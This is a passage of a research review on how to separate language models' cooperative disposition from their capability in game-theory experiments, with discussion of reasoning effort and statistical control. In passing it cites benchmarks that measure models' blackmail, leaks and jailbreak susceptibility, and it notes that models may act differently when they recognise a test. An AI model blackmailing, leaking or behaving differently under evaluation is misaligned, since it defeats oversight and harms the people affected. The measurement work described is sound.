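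A low correlation with capability would be encouraging, but it could have several causes. If every model chose equal splits, the scores would have no differences for capability to explain. If wording and option order determined most of the scores, the correlation would be low because the test was unreliable. Errors could also cancel out. Suppose half of the models are selfish and half are prosocial, and the less capable models in each group have a lapse rate of 40%. With the scores calculated earlier, the capable models average about 22.5 degrees (halfway between 8 and 37), and so do the less capable ones (halfway between 13 and 32). The correlation would be close to zero even though errors had moved every less capable model's score by about 5 degrees.

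A researcher could check for these problems by repeating the slider with different wordings and option orders. If answers vary much more between models than across versions for the same model, the test is measuring something stable. Looking at selfish and prosocial models separately would reveal errors that cancel in the overall correlation. Neither check would show whether a stable equal split comes from concern for the recipient or from a learned rule about fairness. To distinguish these, the researcher would need unfamiliar choices in which the two lead to different answers, such as whether to give up some of one's own points so that a recipient who is already ahead gains many more.

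## What happens when the same model is made to reason for longer?

Allocation tasks limit the influence of capability by making the choice easy. Another approach is to keep the game the same and vary how much the model reasons about it. Many recent models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason in writing before they answer, and a prompt can ask almost any language model to work step by step. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so if a model cooperates 80% of the time at low effort and 30% at high effort, the gap can't come from a difference in training, size or developer.

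A comparison between an ordinary model and one trained to reason doesn't have this advantage. De Melo and colleagues, who compared older and newer models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, acknowledge that the two groups also differed in training data, human feedback, size and safety tuning. Any of these could change how much a model cooperates.

### What extra reasoning could do

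Suppose a researcher has one model play two games, each at low and high reasoning effort. A selfish agent should defect in one game and cooperate in the other. How cooperation changes with effort depends on what the extra reasoning does.

| Effect of extra reasoning | Cooperation where defection pays | Cooperation where cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish agent calculates better | Falls | Rises |
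| A caring agent makes fewer mistakes | Rises | Rises |
| The agent becomes more selfish | Falls | Little change |
| The agent thinks only about the current round | Falls | Falls |
| None, because the agent already understood both games and acts on a settled disposition | Little change | Little change |

If strategic calculation drives a model's cooperation, longer reasoning should push its scores in the two games in opposite directions. If a disposition to cooperate drives it, neither score should move much, unless the model was making mistakes. For example, a caring agent that chooses at random 40% of the time would go from 80% cooperation to 100% in both games if reasoning removed the random choices.

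Three of these five effects lower cooperation in one-shot games, so a study that tests only those games can't distinguish better calculation from greater selfishness.

### People under time pressure

Psychologists have run a similar test on people by hurrying them. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) found that people who decided quickly in a one-shot public goods game contributed more than people who took longer. People told to answer within ten seconds also contributed more than people told to wait. The researchers concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish.

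Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 67 studies found that relying on intuition increased cooperation when a selfish person had nothing to gain from cooperating, but made no clear difference when cooperating could benefit them. This is what we would expect if reflection makes people more selfish without improving their strategy.

A 2017 replication by 21 laboratories weakened the original claim, finding that hurried and unhurried people contributed almost the same amount on average. A difference appeared only when the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time limits. That exclusion could have biased the comparison, because people who can decide within ten seconds may differ from people who can't.

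### Reasoning steps added to GPT-4o

Li and Shirado (2025) adapted the public goods game from the 2012 study in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Four players split a doubled pot equally, so a contributor again gets back only half of what it puts in, and a selfish player contributes nothing.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games when it answered directly. It cooperated less when prompted to work through the decision step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). With five or six steps, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the cooperation rate was 33%. In a separate test, having GPT-4o reconsider its initial decision reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

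The weights were the same throughout, so reasoning must have caused the drop, but it's less clear that it did so through better calculation. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and the last step of one five-step example was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". That step gives the model a goal as well as making it reason for longer.

Li and Shirado also compared existing models in one-shot games, running each model 100 times on each game. The table shows the average share given in the dictator game and the cooperation rates in the other two games, in percent.

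| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Only the Claude comparison uses the same model at two settings. Claude's cooperation fell by 4 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game, while the drops between the OpenAI models and between the Google models were at least 76 points in both games. Much of the difference between those models may therefore come from how their developers trained them. But Claude may be unusual, since GPT-4o's cooperation fell sharply when only the prompt changed.

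With extended thinking, Claude's giving in the dictator game fell by 9 points, about as much as the difference between GPT-4o and o1. The task is so simple that better calculation is unlikely to explain the drop. Extended thinking probably changed how Claude weighed its own share against the recipient's.

Groups made up of GPT-4o, o1 or both played a repeated version of the public goods game. After ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players had earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding. These results show what happens when a user replaces one model with another, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

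### Effort settings in a game with punishment

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a public goods game with optional sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player chose to join either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within each group. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend one token to give another player one token or take three away.

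The reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6 tokens on average, and the four models without built-in reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, but their tests of OpenAI's o3-mini at three effort settings suggest something different.

| Effort of o3-mini | Average contribution | Gave 15 or more tokens | Gave 5 or fewer tokens | Chose the group with sanctions | Earnings per round |
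|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |

o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort. At low and medium effort, it mostly gave about half of its tokens in every round, whatever happened. At high effort, it moved between large and very small contributions, so the shares of high contributors and free riders were both largest there. Whether the model became "more cooperative" depends on which share a researcher counts.

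The extra reasoning did not help the players earn more. At high effort they earned only 37 tokens each per round, compared with 52 if everyone had contributed fully and 40 if nobody had contributed anything. The loss must have come from punishment, which destroys four tokens for each one spent. Low contributions can't explain it, because every contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, and contributions of 12.6 would have brought average earnings to about 47.5. Rewards can't explain it either, because they only move tokens between players.

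These figures don't fit neatly into either kind of game. In a group of seven, a player gets back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes, so it gains by contributing only if that prevents enough punishment or attracts enough reward. Whether it does depends on the other six copies, whose behavior also changed with the effort setting. The high-effort figures also come from a single run, while low and medium effort had five runs each.

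### A sharper switch in Gemini

Kundu and colleagues ran a cleaner test as part of their August 2026 study of similarity between players. They had Gemini play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma at four effort settings and gave it a score for how similarly its partner made decisions. If both players cooperated, each earned 2 points, and if both defected, each earned 1. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator earned 0.

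Suppose Gemini treats a score of X as the probability that its partner will make the same choice, and expects the partner to defect otherwise. Cooperating then earns 2X points on average and defecting earns 1 point, so cooperating is better when X is above 50%. The threshold is the same if Gemini expects the partner to cooperate otherwise.

At every effort setting, Gemini defected at low similarity scores and cooperated at high ones. The switch was most gradual at low effort. At high effort it was sharp, close to the calculated rule of always defecting below 50% and always cooperating above it. More reasoning made Gemini follow the incentive more precisely and did not simply make it less cooperative. A one-shot game without similarity scores would not have shown this.

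The models' written reasoning also suggests that they were calculating. Across the study, the models considered their own payoff in almost all of their reasoning and rarely aimed for the highest combined payoff.

However, philosophers disagree about whether a selfish agent should use this calculation. Gemini's choice is evidence about what a similar partner will do, but it doesn't cause the partner to do it. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, reasoning that defection earns more whatever the partner chooses. Reasoning for longer could make a model with that view defect more consistently. At the lowest effort setting, the researchers also changed the prompt to ask for a decision without any reasoning, which makes the results harder to compare with those from other settings.

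### Seven models in four games

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison within models. They had copies of seven open models play the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game for up to 500 rounds. The models reasoned briefly in writing before each choice in one condition and gave only the choice in the other. The prompt always gave a 99% chance of another round and instructed the models to maximize their long-run payoff.

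The researchers also varied how many past rounds the players could see. A selfish player who sees no past rounds should defect, as in a one-shot game, but players who see two can sustain cooperation by responding to each other. The table shows the seven models' average cooperation rates, in percent, calculated from the published rates for each model.

| Game | No past rounds visible, without reasoning → with reasoning | Two past rounds visible, without reasoning → with reasoning |
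|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 97 → 43 | 99.5 → 98 |
| Public goods game | 49 → 14 | 75 → 78 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 57 → 31 | 64 → 74 |
| Trust game | 3 → 4 | 62 → 58 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation substantially in three of the four games when players couldn't see the past. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated less. Mistral 7B's cooperation fell the least, from 100% to 82%, and Gemma 3 12B's fell the most, from 99.9% to 2.7%. In the trust game, cooperation was already close to zero, so it could hardly fall.

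Since the reasoning setting moved three scores in the same direction, it could create correlations between them. A researcher who compared some models with reasoning on and others with it off could find that models that cooperated more in one of these games also cooperated more in the others, even if the models had identical dispositions.

The other half of the prediction, that reasoning raises cooperation when cooperating is in the model's interest, has much weaker support. With two rounds visible, the models already cooperated almost all the time in the prisoner's dilemma, leaving little room for an increase. In the public goods game, the small average increase comes entirely from Gemma, whose cooperation rate rose from 0% to 74%. The other six models' average fell from 88% to 79%.

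In the traveler's dilemma, the increase comes from Llama 4 Scout, whose cooperation rate rose from 0.7% to 99.2%. The average for the other models fell from 74% to 70%. Llama 4 Scout's jump is misleading because only the highest price, 5, counted as cooperation. Without reasoning, its average payoff was 4.0 points, so its copies were almost always agreeing on a price of 4. Reasoning raised a price that was already nearly cooperative, rather than replacing defection with cooperation.

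Longer histories produced some results that selfish calculation can't explain. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. Reasoning lowered its average payoff from 10 points a round to 4.7, even though its instructions were to maximize its long-run payoff.

Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that written reasoning often lists past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, they trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. After training, its cooperation with 80 rounds visible rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training. This supports their explanation, but 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

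The experiment's design limits what it can show about disposition. The instruction to maximize payoffs discourages a model from acting on any concern for its partner. The standard prompt also told players that their partner would see their choice in later rounds, which was untrue when no history was visible. A model that believed this had a selfish reason to cooperate, so the games without history weren't quite one-shot.

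The results without reasoning are also odd when three past rounds were visible. In the public goods game, Gemma contributed 79% of the time with three visible rounds but never with any other number. With reasoning, it contributed 71% of the time when three rounds were visible, so some reasoning runs may have ended up in the condition without reasoning. Comparing the results with two visible rounds avoids these figures.

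### Averages that hardly change

Affonso tested two models with thinking on and off, mostly in games of ten rounds. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. Both pairs of results look like evidence that a model's disposition to cooperate is stable.

They could equally result from effects that cancel out across the scripted opponents. If thinking raised cooperation with tit-for-tat and lowered it with a partner who always cooperated, the overall rate might not change. Testing the disposition explanation would require separate cooperation rates for each opponent, and for the last round, at both settings.

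CoopEval also ran a Gemini model with and without reasoning, and its mix of one-shot games and incentives to cooperate is closer to what this test needs. But this is only one pair, and both versions were told to maximize their own points.

### Checking that effort changed

A higher effort setting doesn't always make a model reason more. Hu and Wang (*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, 2026) gave two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, six kinds of reasoning problems at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the average length of the reasoning was almost the same at every setting. It changed more on problems that needed longer reasoning, but only modestly. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works mainly as an upper limit on how much the model can write, while training determines how much it writes within that limit.

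If a model reasons for the same length at low and high effort settings, unchanged cooperation is not evidence about its disposition. Researchers should therefore record the length of the reasoning in each game, just as psychologists have to check whether hurried participants met the deadline. Reasoning length is least likely to change in simple games, because a model may need only a few sentences to compare four payoffs at any setting.

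A model can reason for longer without reasoning well, as Llama's losses in the trust game show. A game with a clear selfish optimum can provide a second check on whether the reasoning improved. If extra effort improves calculation, a model told to maximize its points should earn more against a fixed partner. The partner has to stay fixed because copies of a model playing each other can all earn less when each gets better at pursuing its own interest.

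### Values and answers that need no visible reasoning

Reasoning can raise moral considerations as well as payoffs. Affonso found that Claude models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models, and that the newest ones still did so in the last round, when cooperating could no longer benefit them. Longer reasoning might make such a model more likely to consider a principle it would otherwise have overlooked. It could then cooperate more in one-shot games, just as a caring agent does when it makes fewer mistakes.

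A harmony game can help show whether longer reasoning reduces a model's random errors or changes what it values or remembers. A caring agent that makes many mistakes at low effort should make them in the harmony game too. If the model always cooperates in that game at both effort settings, but cooperates more in the one-shot dilemma at high effort, the second explanation is more likely. Researchers could also compare a prompt that asks only for payoff calculations with one that asks for reasoning of any kind.

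A model may also reach the selfish answer without writing out any reasoning. In Li and Shirado's experiment, DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas despite having no built-in reasoning step. It could have learned the standard answer in training, or the payoffs may be simple enough to compare while it produces its first word. Kundu and colleagues likewise found that Gemini switched from defection to cooperation even when asked for an immediate decision.

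If a model has memorized the selfish optimum or can calculate it instantly, reasoning for longer will have little effect on how much it cooperates, even if it is entirely selfish. A researcher who saw no change in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma could therefore mistake such an answer for a disposition. Games with unfamiliar rules and harder payoffs would make this mistake less likely, provided that the model gets measurably better at finding the selfish optimum when it reasons for longer.

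## Should capability be removed from a measure of cooperativeness at all?

Paired games, allocation tasks and changes of reasoning effort all deal with capability during data collection. Researchers can also adjust for it afterwards, using statistics to compare models as if they were equally capable. Adjustment can correct a misleading result, but it can also remove what the researcher wanted to measure. Which happens depends on what causes what, and researchers can't determine that from correlations alone, because different causal structures can produce the same correlations.

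### What adjustment does

If two cooperation scores are correlated only because capability affects both, as with the imagined selfish and random agents, adjusting for capability removes the correlation. This is the standard case for adjusting. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) calls a common cause of two variables a "good control" because adjusting for it removes bias.

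Training may instead produce cooperation by raising capability. Suppose a training method raises cooperation in a repeated game by 25 percentage points, 20 because the models plan further ahead and 5 because they care more about their partners. If a researcher compares trained and untrained models of equal capability, only the 5 points remain. A developer who wants to know whether the training makes models cooperate needs the full 25. Cinelli and colleagues warn that adjusting for an intermediate step like this blocks the effect being estimated.

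A researcher who wants to know whether training changed the models' disposition does want the 5 points, but adjusting for capability may not estimate them correctly. An untrained model that matches a trained one in capability must have gained it some other way, perhaps by being larger. If size also affects cooperation other than through capability, the comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of training.

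Capability could even help create the disposition. Affonso suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms they absorbed in pretraining. If he is right, adjusting for capability removes some real differences in how much models care about others.

Capability and disposition may also be correlated only because the same developers invest in both. Suppose disposition correlates at 0.6 with each of two scores and capability affects neither. The scores then correlate at 0.36, entirely because of disposition. Adjusting for capability lowers that correlation to 0.30 if disposition and capability correlate at 0.5, and to 0.17 if they correlate at 0.8. In the second case, a researcher might wrongly conclude that capability had produced about half of the original correlation.

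Changing the reasoning effort of a single model can help distinguish these cases, although more reasoning improves only some abilities.

Safety benchmark results suggest that a model's developer matters even among similarly capable models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two exams, MMLU and GPQA. They also tested how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for the fictional scenarios and +0.26 for jailbreaks. After adjustment for capability, the developer still accounted for about 34% of the differences in the scenario ranking and about 57% in the jailbreak ranking. Some of this would arise by chance with so few models per developer, and the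 exams don't measure skills such as planning.

Adjusting for capability makes little difference when capability is almost unrelated to the scores. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena.

### Capability as part of cooperation

The strongest reason not to adjust for capability is that an agent may need it to be a good partner. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) treats understanding, communication and commitment as cooperative capabilities. It illustrates understanding with a game in which two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or D. The table shows Row's points first.

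| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column earns more from C whatever Row does, while Row earns most when both work on the same problem. If Row knows what Column prefers, it chooses C and both earn 1 point. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose either problem, it expects 0.45 points from C and 0.5 from D, so it chooses D. Row then earns nothing and Column earns 0.5. Row chooses D because it doesn't understand what Column wants, not because it wants to harm Column.

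Communication helps players settle on a better equilibrium when there are several. Commitment can help even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, when a player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if its partner does. An agent without these skills may miss agreements that would benefit everyone, however much it cares about others.

If "cooperativeness" means success at reaching such agreements, capability is part of the definition. *The regression trap*, which discusses psychological research on behavior change, points out that when two concepts overlap in definition, the variation they share belongs to both. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* describes a related mistake in research on social status. Researchers who adjust several measures of status for one another and read each result as that measure's effect implicitly assume that whatever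 the measures share has no effect, even though it may be the core of the concept.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about IQ. Reviewers often ask researchers who study children with neurodevelopmental disorders to adjust memory and other cognitive scores for IQ. Dennis, Francis and colleagues (2009), in *Why IQ is not a covariate in cognitive studies of neurodevelopmental disorders*, object that the disorder affects IQ too, so the adjustment removes part of what the researchers are studying. They cite the example of two kinds of corn that naturally differ in height. Adjusting their yields to a common height is meaningless, because making the plants equally tall would change the plants themselves. A small language model adjusted to the capability of a frontier model is similarly hypothetical, and its estimated behavior may be an extrapolation from models that work quite differently.

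These objections are weaker against the narrow definition of a disposition to cooperate used here. An agent has to understand the choice to accept a loss for someone else's benefit, but understanding it doesn't make the agent any more willing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which concept researchers want to measure. Dafoe and colleagues explicitly take agents' basic preferences as given and ask how agents can achieve joint gains, so removing capability would remove much of what they study.

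They also acknowledge that capability can undermine cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds, backward induction leads selfish players to defect immediately if they know the number, know that their partner knows it, and so on for at least as many levels as there are rounds. With fewer levels, cooperation can survive. A score for cooperative capability therefore can't replace a record of how often an agent cooperates.

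### Selection among released models

Researchers outside AI companies can usually test only the models that developers release. If developers choose these partly for capability and partly for good behavior, the two traits can correlate among released models even if they are unrelated among all the models they train.

*Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits students with high academic ability, high sporting ability or both. Among admitted students, the two abilities correlate negatively, because the university turned away everyone who lacked both.

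A developer could do the same with models. Suppose it trains 100, of which half are capable and half are agreeable, and the two traits are uncorrelated. It releases every model except the 25 that are neither capable nor agreeable. Half of the 50 capable models released are agreeable, compared with all 25 of the less capable ones, so the correlation between the traits is −0.5 among released models.

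Other release policies have different effects. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) explain in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that selection can create a positive correlation, a negative one or none, depending on how the traits combine. If a developer sets a separate minimum for each trait, unrelated traits stay unrelated. If it ranks models by the sum of the two traits and releases the top half, the correlation is about −0.47 for normally distributed traits, or about −0.71 if it releases only the top tenth. A positive correlation can arise if the developer releases most of the models that have both traits and only a few of the others.

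Selection has produced misleading correlations in real data. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, examined a long-running study of families in south-west England. Among about 7,000 mothers, a genetic score for smoking was unrelated to whether they had a degree. In a smaller group, selected because the families had given DNA samples at several ages, mothers with higher scores were more likely to have a degree. Smokers were less likely to be in this group and graduates were more likely to be, which could explain the correlation.

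Adjustment can cause the same problem. Munafò and colleagues note that adjusting for a variable is equivalent to comparing only cases that have the same value. If both capability and a considerate manner win votes on Chatbot Arena, then among models with equal ratings, the less capable ones will tend to be more considerate. Adjusting for the rating could therefore create a negative relationship between capability and disposition where none existed.

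The choice of models can matter even when all of them are public. In the fictional scenarios that tested for blackmail and leaks, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety among 21 models. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 models they added later and −0.16 across all 40, though the change could be due to chance. They had also seen an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, which had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but the trade-off disappeared when they tested 18. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

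Without data on unreleased models, researchers can't tell how much selection has affected the correlation between capability and disposition. Adjusting for capability helps if one score reflects capability and the other reflects disposition, because it removes the correlation that selection created between them. If both scores reflect disposition, adjusting removes some of the variation the researcher wants to study.

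### Measuring the parts separately

Researchers could avoid using a single cooperation score. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli proposes breaking cooperative behavior down into capabilities and propensities. Some researchers would measure how strongly an agent has each property, and others would study how the property affects interactions. As an example of the second kind of work, she cites evidence that agents manage shared resources more sustainably when they consider what would happen if everybody acted as they do.

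Her list has five groups of properties:

- motives, such as altruism and spite
- understanding of oneself and others
- communication and commitments, including trustworthiness and deception
- responses to social norms
- strategic intelligence, such as finding equilibria and avoiding exploitation

Tilli doubts that more prisoner's dilemma experiments will reveal how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are very simple, they probably appeared in models' training data, and small changes in wording can alter the results. Models may also recognize an artificial game as a test and behave differently. Researchers who study one property at a time can test it with many different tasks and check whether it changes as general capability increases.

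Separating capability from cooperativeness would make it easier to find out why an agent fails. Suppose reaching an agreement requires an agent to be both willing and able, and the two are independent. An agent that is willing 90% of the time and able 50% of the time succeeds in 45% of cases, and so does one with the percentages reversed. The first needs better skills, while the second needs a reason to cooperate. Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 showed a similar contrast in the information-sharing experiment, where one did badly at asking for information and the other at sending it.

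The example also shows why a uniform correction for capability can fail. Raising ability from 50% to 90% increases success by 36 percentage points for an agent that is willing 90% of the time, but by only 4 points for one that is willing 10% of the time. Subtracting the same amount from both agents' scores would not recover how willing they are.

Separate tests solve the problem only partly because, as Tilli recognizes, strategic incompetence can distort them too. She also worries that omitting or badly defining an important property could make earlier analysis obsolete, so she would keep simulated interactions to check predictions based on the separate tests. A later version of the proposal, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when agents interact, which tests of a single agent would miss.

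### What the score is for

Wang and colleagues argue that a score is valid only for a particular use. In AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks they examined, models are given harmful tasks and get a higher safety score the less of each task they complete. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest safety score of 18 models but the second-lowest score on GPQA's science questions. It may have refused some tasks and failed at others. Someone deciding whether to use this exact model for a fixed purpose may not care which, since the harm doesn't happen in either case, but anyone planning to give it better tools needs to know, because a failed attempt might then succeed.

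A company choosing an agent to negotiate repeatedly with the same suppliers may reasonably want the one that performs best overall, whether it cooperates out of concern for others or because it plans ahead. Adjusting for capability would make the company worse at predicting which agent that is. Griffith and colleagues note that confounding can improve predictions as long as the underlying causes stay the same, and that even selection can help if it works the same way in the new sample.

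That advantage can disappear when the incentives change. If the contract is about to end, an agent that cooperated only to keep the suppliers' business no longer has a reason to. The company needs to know the agent's disposition to predict what it will do.

The agent's capability also matters, because two agents with the same disposition will behave differently if one chooses at random more often.

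## Can statistical control remove the effect of capability?

Researchers comparing the dispositions of unequally capable models can try to remove the effect of capability statistically. The usual tool is *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains between two scores after removing the effect of a third variable from both.

To calculate it, the researcher predicts each model's score in game X from its capability index, using the straight line that best fits the data, and subtracts the prediction from the actual score. The difference, called a residual, shows whether the model cooperated more or less than is typical for its capability. The researcher does the same for game Y and correlates the two sets of residuals. A formula gives the same answer directly, with Z as the index and r(X,Y) as the correlation between X and Y:

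partial correlation = [r(X,Y) − r(X,Z) × r(Y,Z)] / √{[1 − r(X,Z)²] × [1 − r(Y,Z)²]}

Suppose two games have nothing in common except capability, and each has a capability loading of 0.7. Their scores then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the index measures capability perfectly, each game also correlates with the index at 0.7. The numerator of the partial correlation is therefore 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0, so controlling for the index completely removes the effect of capability.

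Multiple regression does the same with several controls at once. The researcher predicts the score in game Y from the score in game X, the index and any other relevant variables, such as model size. If the coefficient on game X is zero, game X adds nothing to the prediction.

Both methods normally assume that capability has a straight-line effect. If cooperation instead falls and then rises as capability increases, controlling for the index may remove almost none of capability's effect. Adding the square of the index to the regression can help when the curve is simple.

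### What an imperfect index leaves behind

An index's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from the thing the researcher wants to measure. An index with a reliability of 0.7 correlates with capability at √0.7, or 0.84, and so with each game at 0.7 × 0.84 = 0.59. The partial correlation is then

(0.49 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343) = 0.22.

Nearly half of the original correlation remains after control, although the games share nothing but capability. If capability raises cooperation in one game and lowers it in the other, the correlation is −0.49 before control and −0.22 after it. A better index of capability removes more of the correlation, but even a very good one doesn't remove all of it.

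| Reliability of the index | Correlation left after control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise in hot weather, and their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. An unwary analyst would have concluded from the ratings that ice cream sales help predict drownings even after controlling for heat.

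Larger samples make this mistake more likely, because they make it easier to detect the correlation that the control failed to remove. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that with a reliability of 0.8, a test intended to have a 5% false-positive rate would have a rate of 9% for 300 cases and 25% for 30,000 cases, although the confounding was weaker in the larger sample. Bayesian methods have the same problem unless they account for the measurement error.

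For language models, random noise may be a smaller problem than measuring the wrong ability, since researchers can give a model thousands of benchmark questions. Even a precise index can measure the wrong ability. If strategic competence affects behavior in the games and correlates with general capability at 0.84, controlling for a perfect measure of general capability still leaves a correlation of 0.22. If the two abilities correlate at 0.7, the remaining correlation is 0.33.

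This concern is realistic because common benchmarks overlap so much. The general factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They see this as a limitation of current testing as well as evidence for a general factor. A skill that those benchmarks neglect, such as planning against an opponent, might hardly affect the index.

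Controlling for more benchmarks reduces the remaining correlation slowly. If every benchmark has a loading of 0.7 on the same capability as the games, controlling for one leaves a correlation of 0.33, controlling for three leaves 0.20, and controlling for ten leaves 0.08. The remaining correlation would be larger if the benchmarks all missed the same part of strategic competence.

*Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (Press, 2025) shows that such correlations can persist in real data even after many controls. Press tested a deliberately implausible idea, that drinking alcohol directly leads people to inhale substances such as glue and spray paint, on a survey of 56,705 Americans. After he controlled for 13 characteristics such as age, income and health, drinking still predicted the use of all 11 inhalants. Adding marijuana, hallucinogens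 and cigarettes as controls weakened the associations, but three remained statistically significant after more than 20 controls. Press considers this steady weakening a warning sign, because controls that the survey didn't include might have removed the remaining associations. Cooperation researchers could check for the same pattern by adding their capability benchmarks as controls one at a time.

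### Including the error in the model

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the underlying variables and their measurement errors together. With several benchmarks, the model can estimate reliability from how strongly they correlate. With a single index, the researcher has to assume a reliability and should try a range of values. In the example with a partial correlation of 0.22, the corrected estimate is 0.18 if the assumed reliability is 0.9, 0.11 if it is 0.8, zero if it is 0.7 and −0.19 if it is 0.6. A claim about disposition is weak if it holds only when the index is assumed to be almost perfectly reliable.

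Accounting for measurement error in the control requires many more cases. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations of strong confounding, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 in 80% of attempts required about 80 cases when the control was measured perfectly, 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 when its reliability was 0.4. By comparison, Affonso tested 25 models and Kumar and colleagues tested 41.

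Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, checked this kind of correction against an experiment. The experimenters had asked people whether they preferred training in mathematics or vocabulary, then randomly assigned them to one. Keeping only the people who got their preference produced a sample that looked self-selected. In the full experiment, mathematics training raised scores on a later test by 0.76 points. In the self-selected sample, ordinary regression with a 12-question pretest as a control estimated the gain at 1.24 points. Estimating mathematical ability, the choice of training and the test result in one model gave an estimate of 0.73 points. These results come from a single dataset, and the method assumes that the researcher has the right equations and knows all the confounds.

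### Separate factors for capability and cooperation

The loading model from earlier can become a statistical model of this kind if the researcher adds benchmark scores to the game scores:

benchmark score = *a* × capability + noise

game score = λ × disposition + γ × capability + noise

The benchmarks identify capability, on the assumption that caring about others doesn't improve a model's scores on them. The disposition factor captures the remaining correlation among game results that capability doesn't explain.

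If disposition and capability may be correlated, the equations alone can't separate them. Suppose a researcher redefines disposition as "disposition plus half of capability" and lowers each game's γ by half of its λ. Every predicted score stays the same, so the data fit both definitions equally well. The researcher has to assume either that disposition and capability are unrelated or that capability has no effect on at least one task. The best candidate for such a task is a simple allocation task, although errors can affect it too. McAuliffe and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they picked returns in the trust game as the reference for their general factor.

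Calling the second factor "disposition" is another assumption, because the factor would also reflect any strategic competence that the benchmarks miss and any shared habit of picking the option that sounds helpful.

Kearns proposes also separating capability from model size. In this structured model, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence benchmark scores, with some error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better than a standard factor model did, and it removed a dominant factor that seemed to represent size. Adding cooperation scores could show whether large models cooperate differently because they are more capable or for some other reason related to their size. But Haznitrama and colleagues say a valid factor analysis needs more than 100 AI models, and the structured model with cooperation scores would have even more quantities to estimate.

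### How many independent cases?

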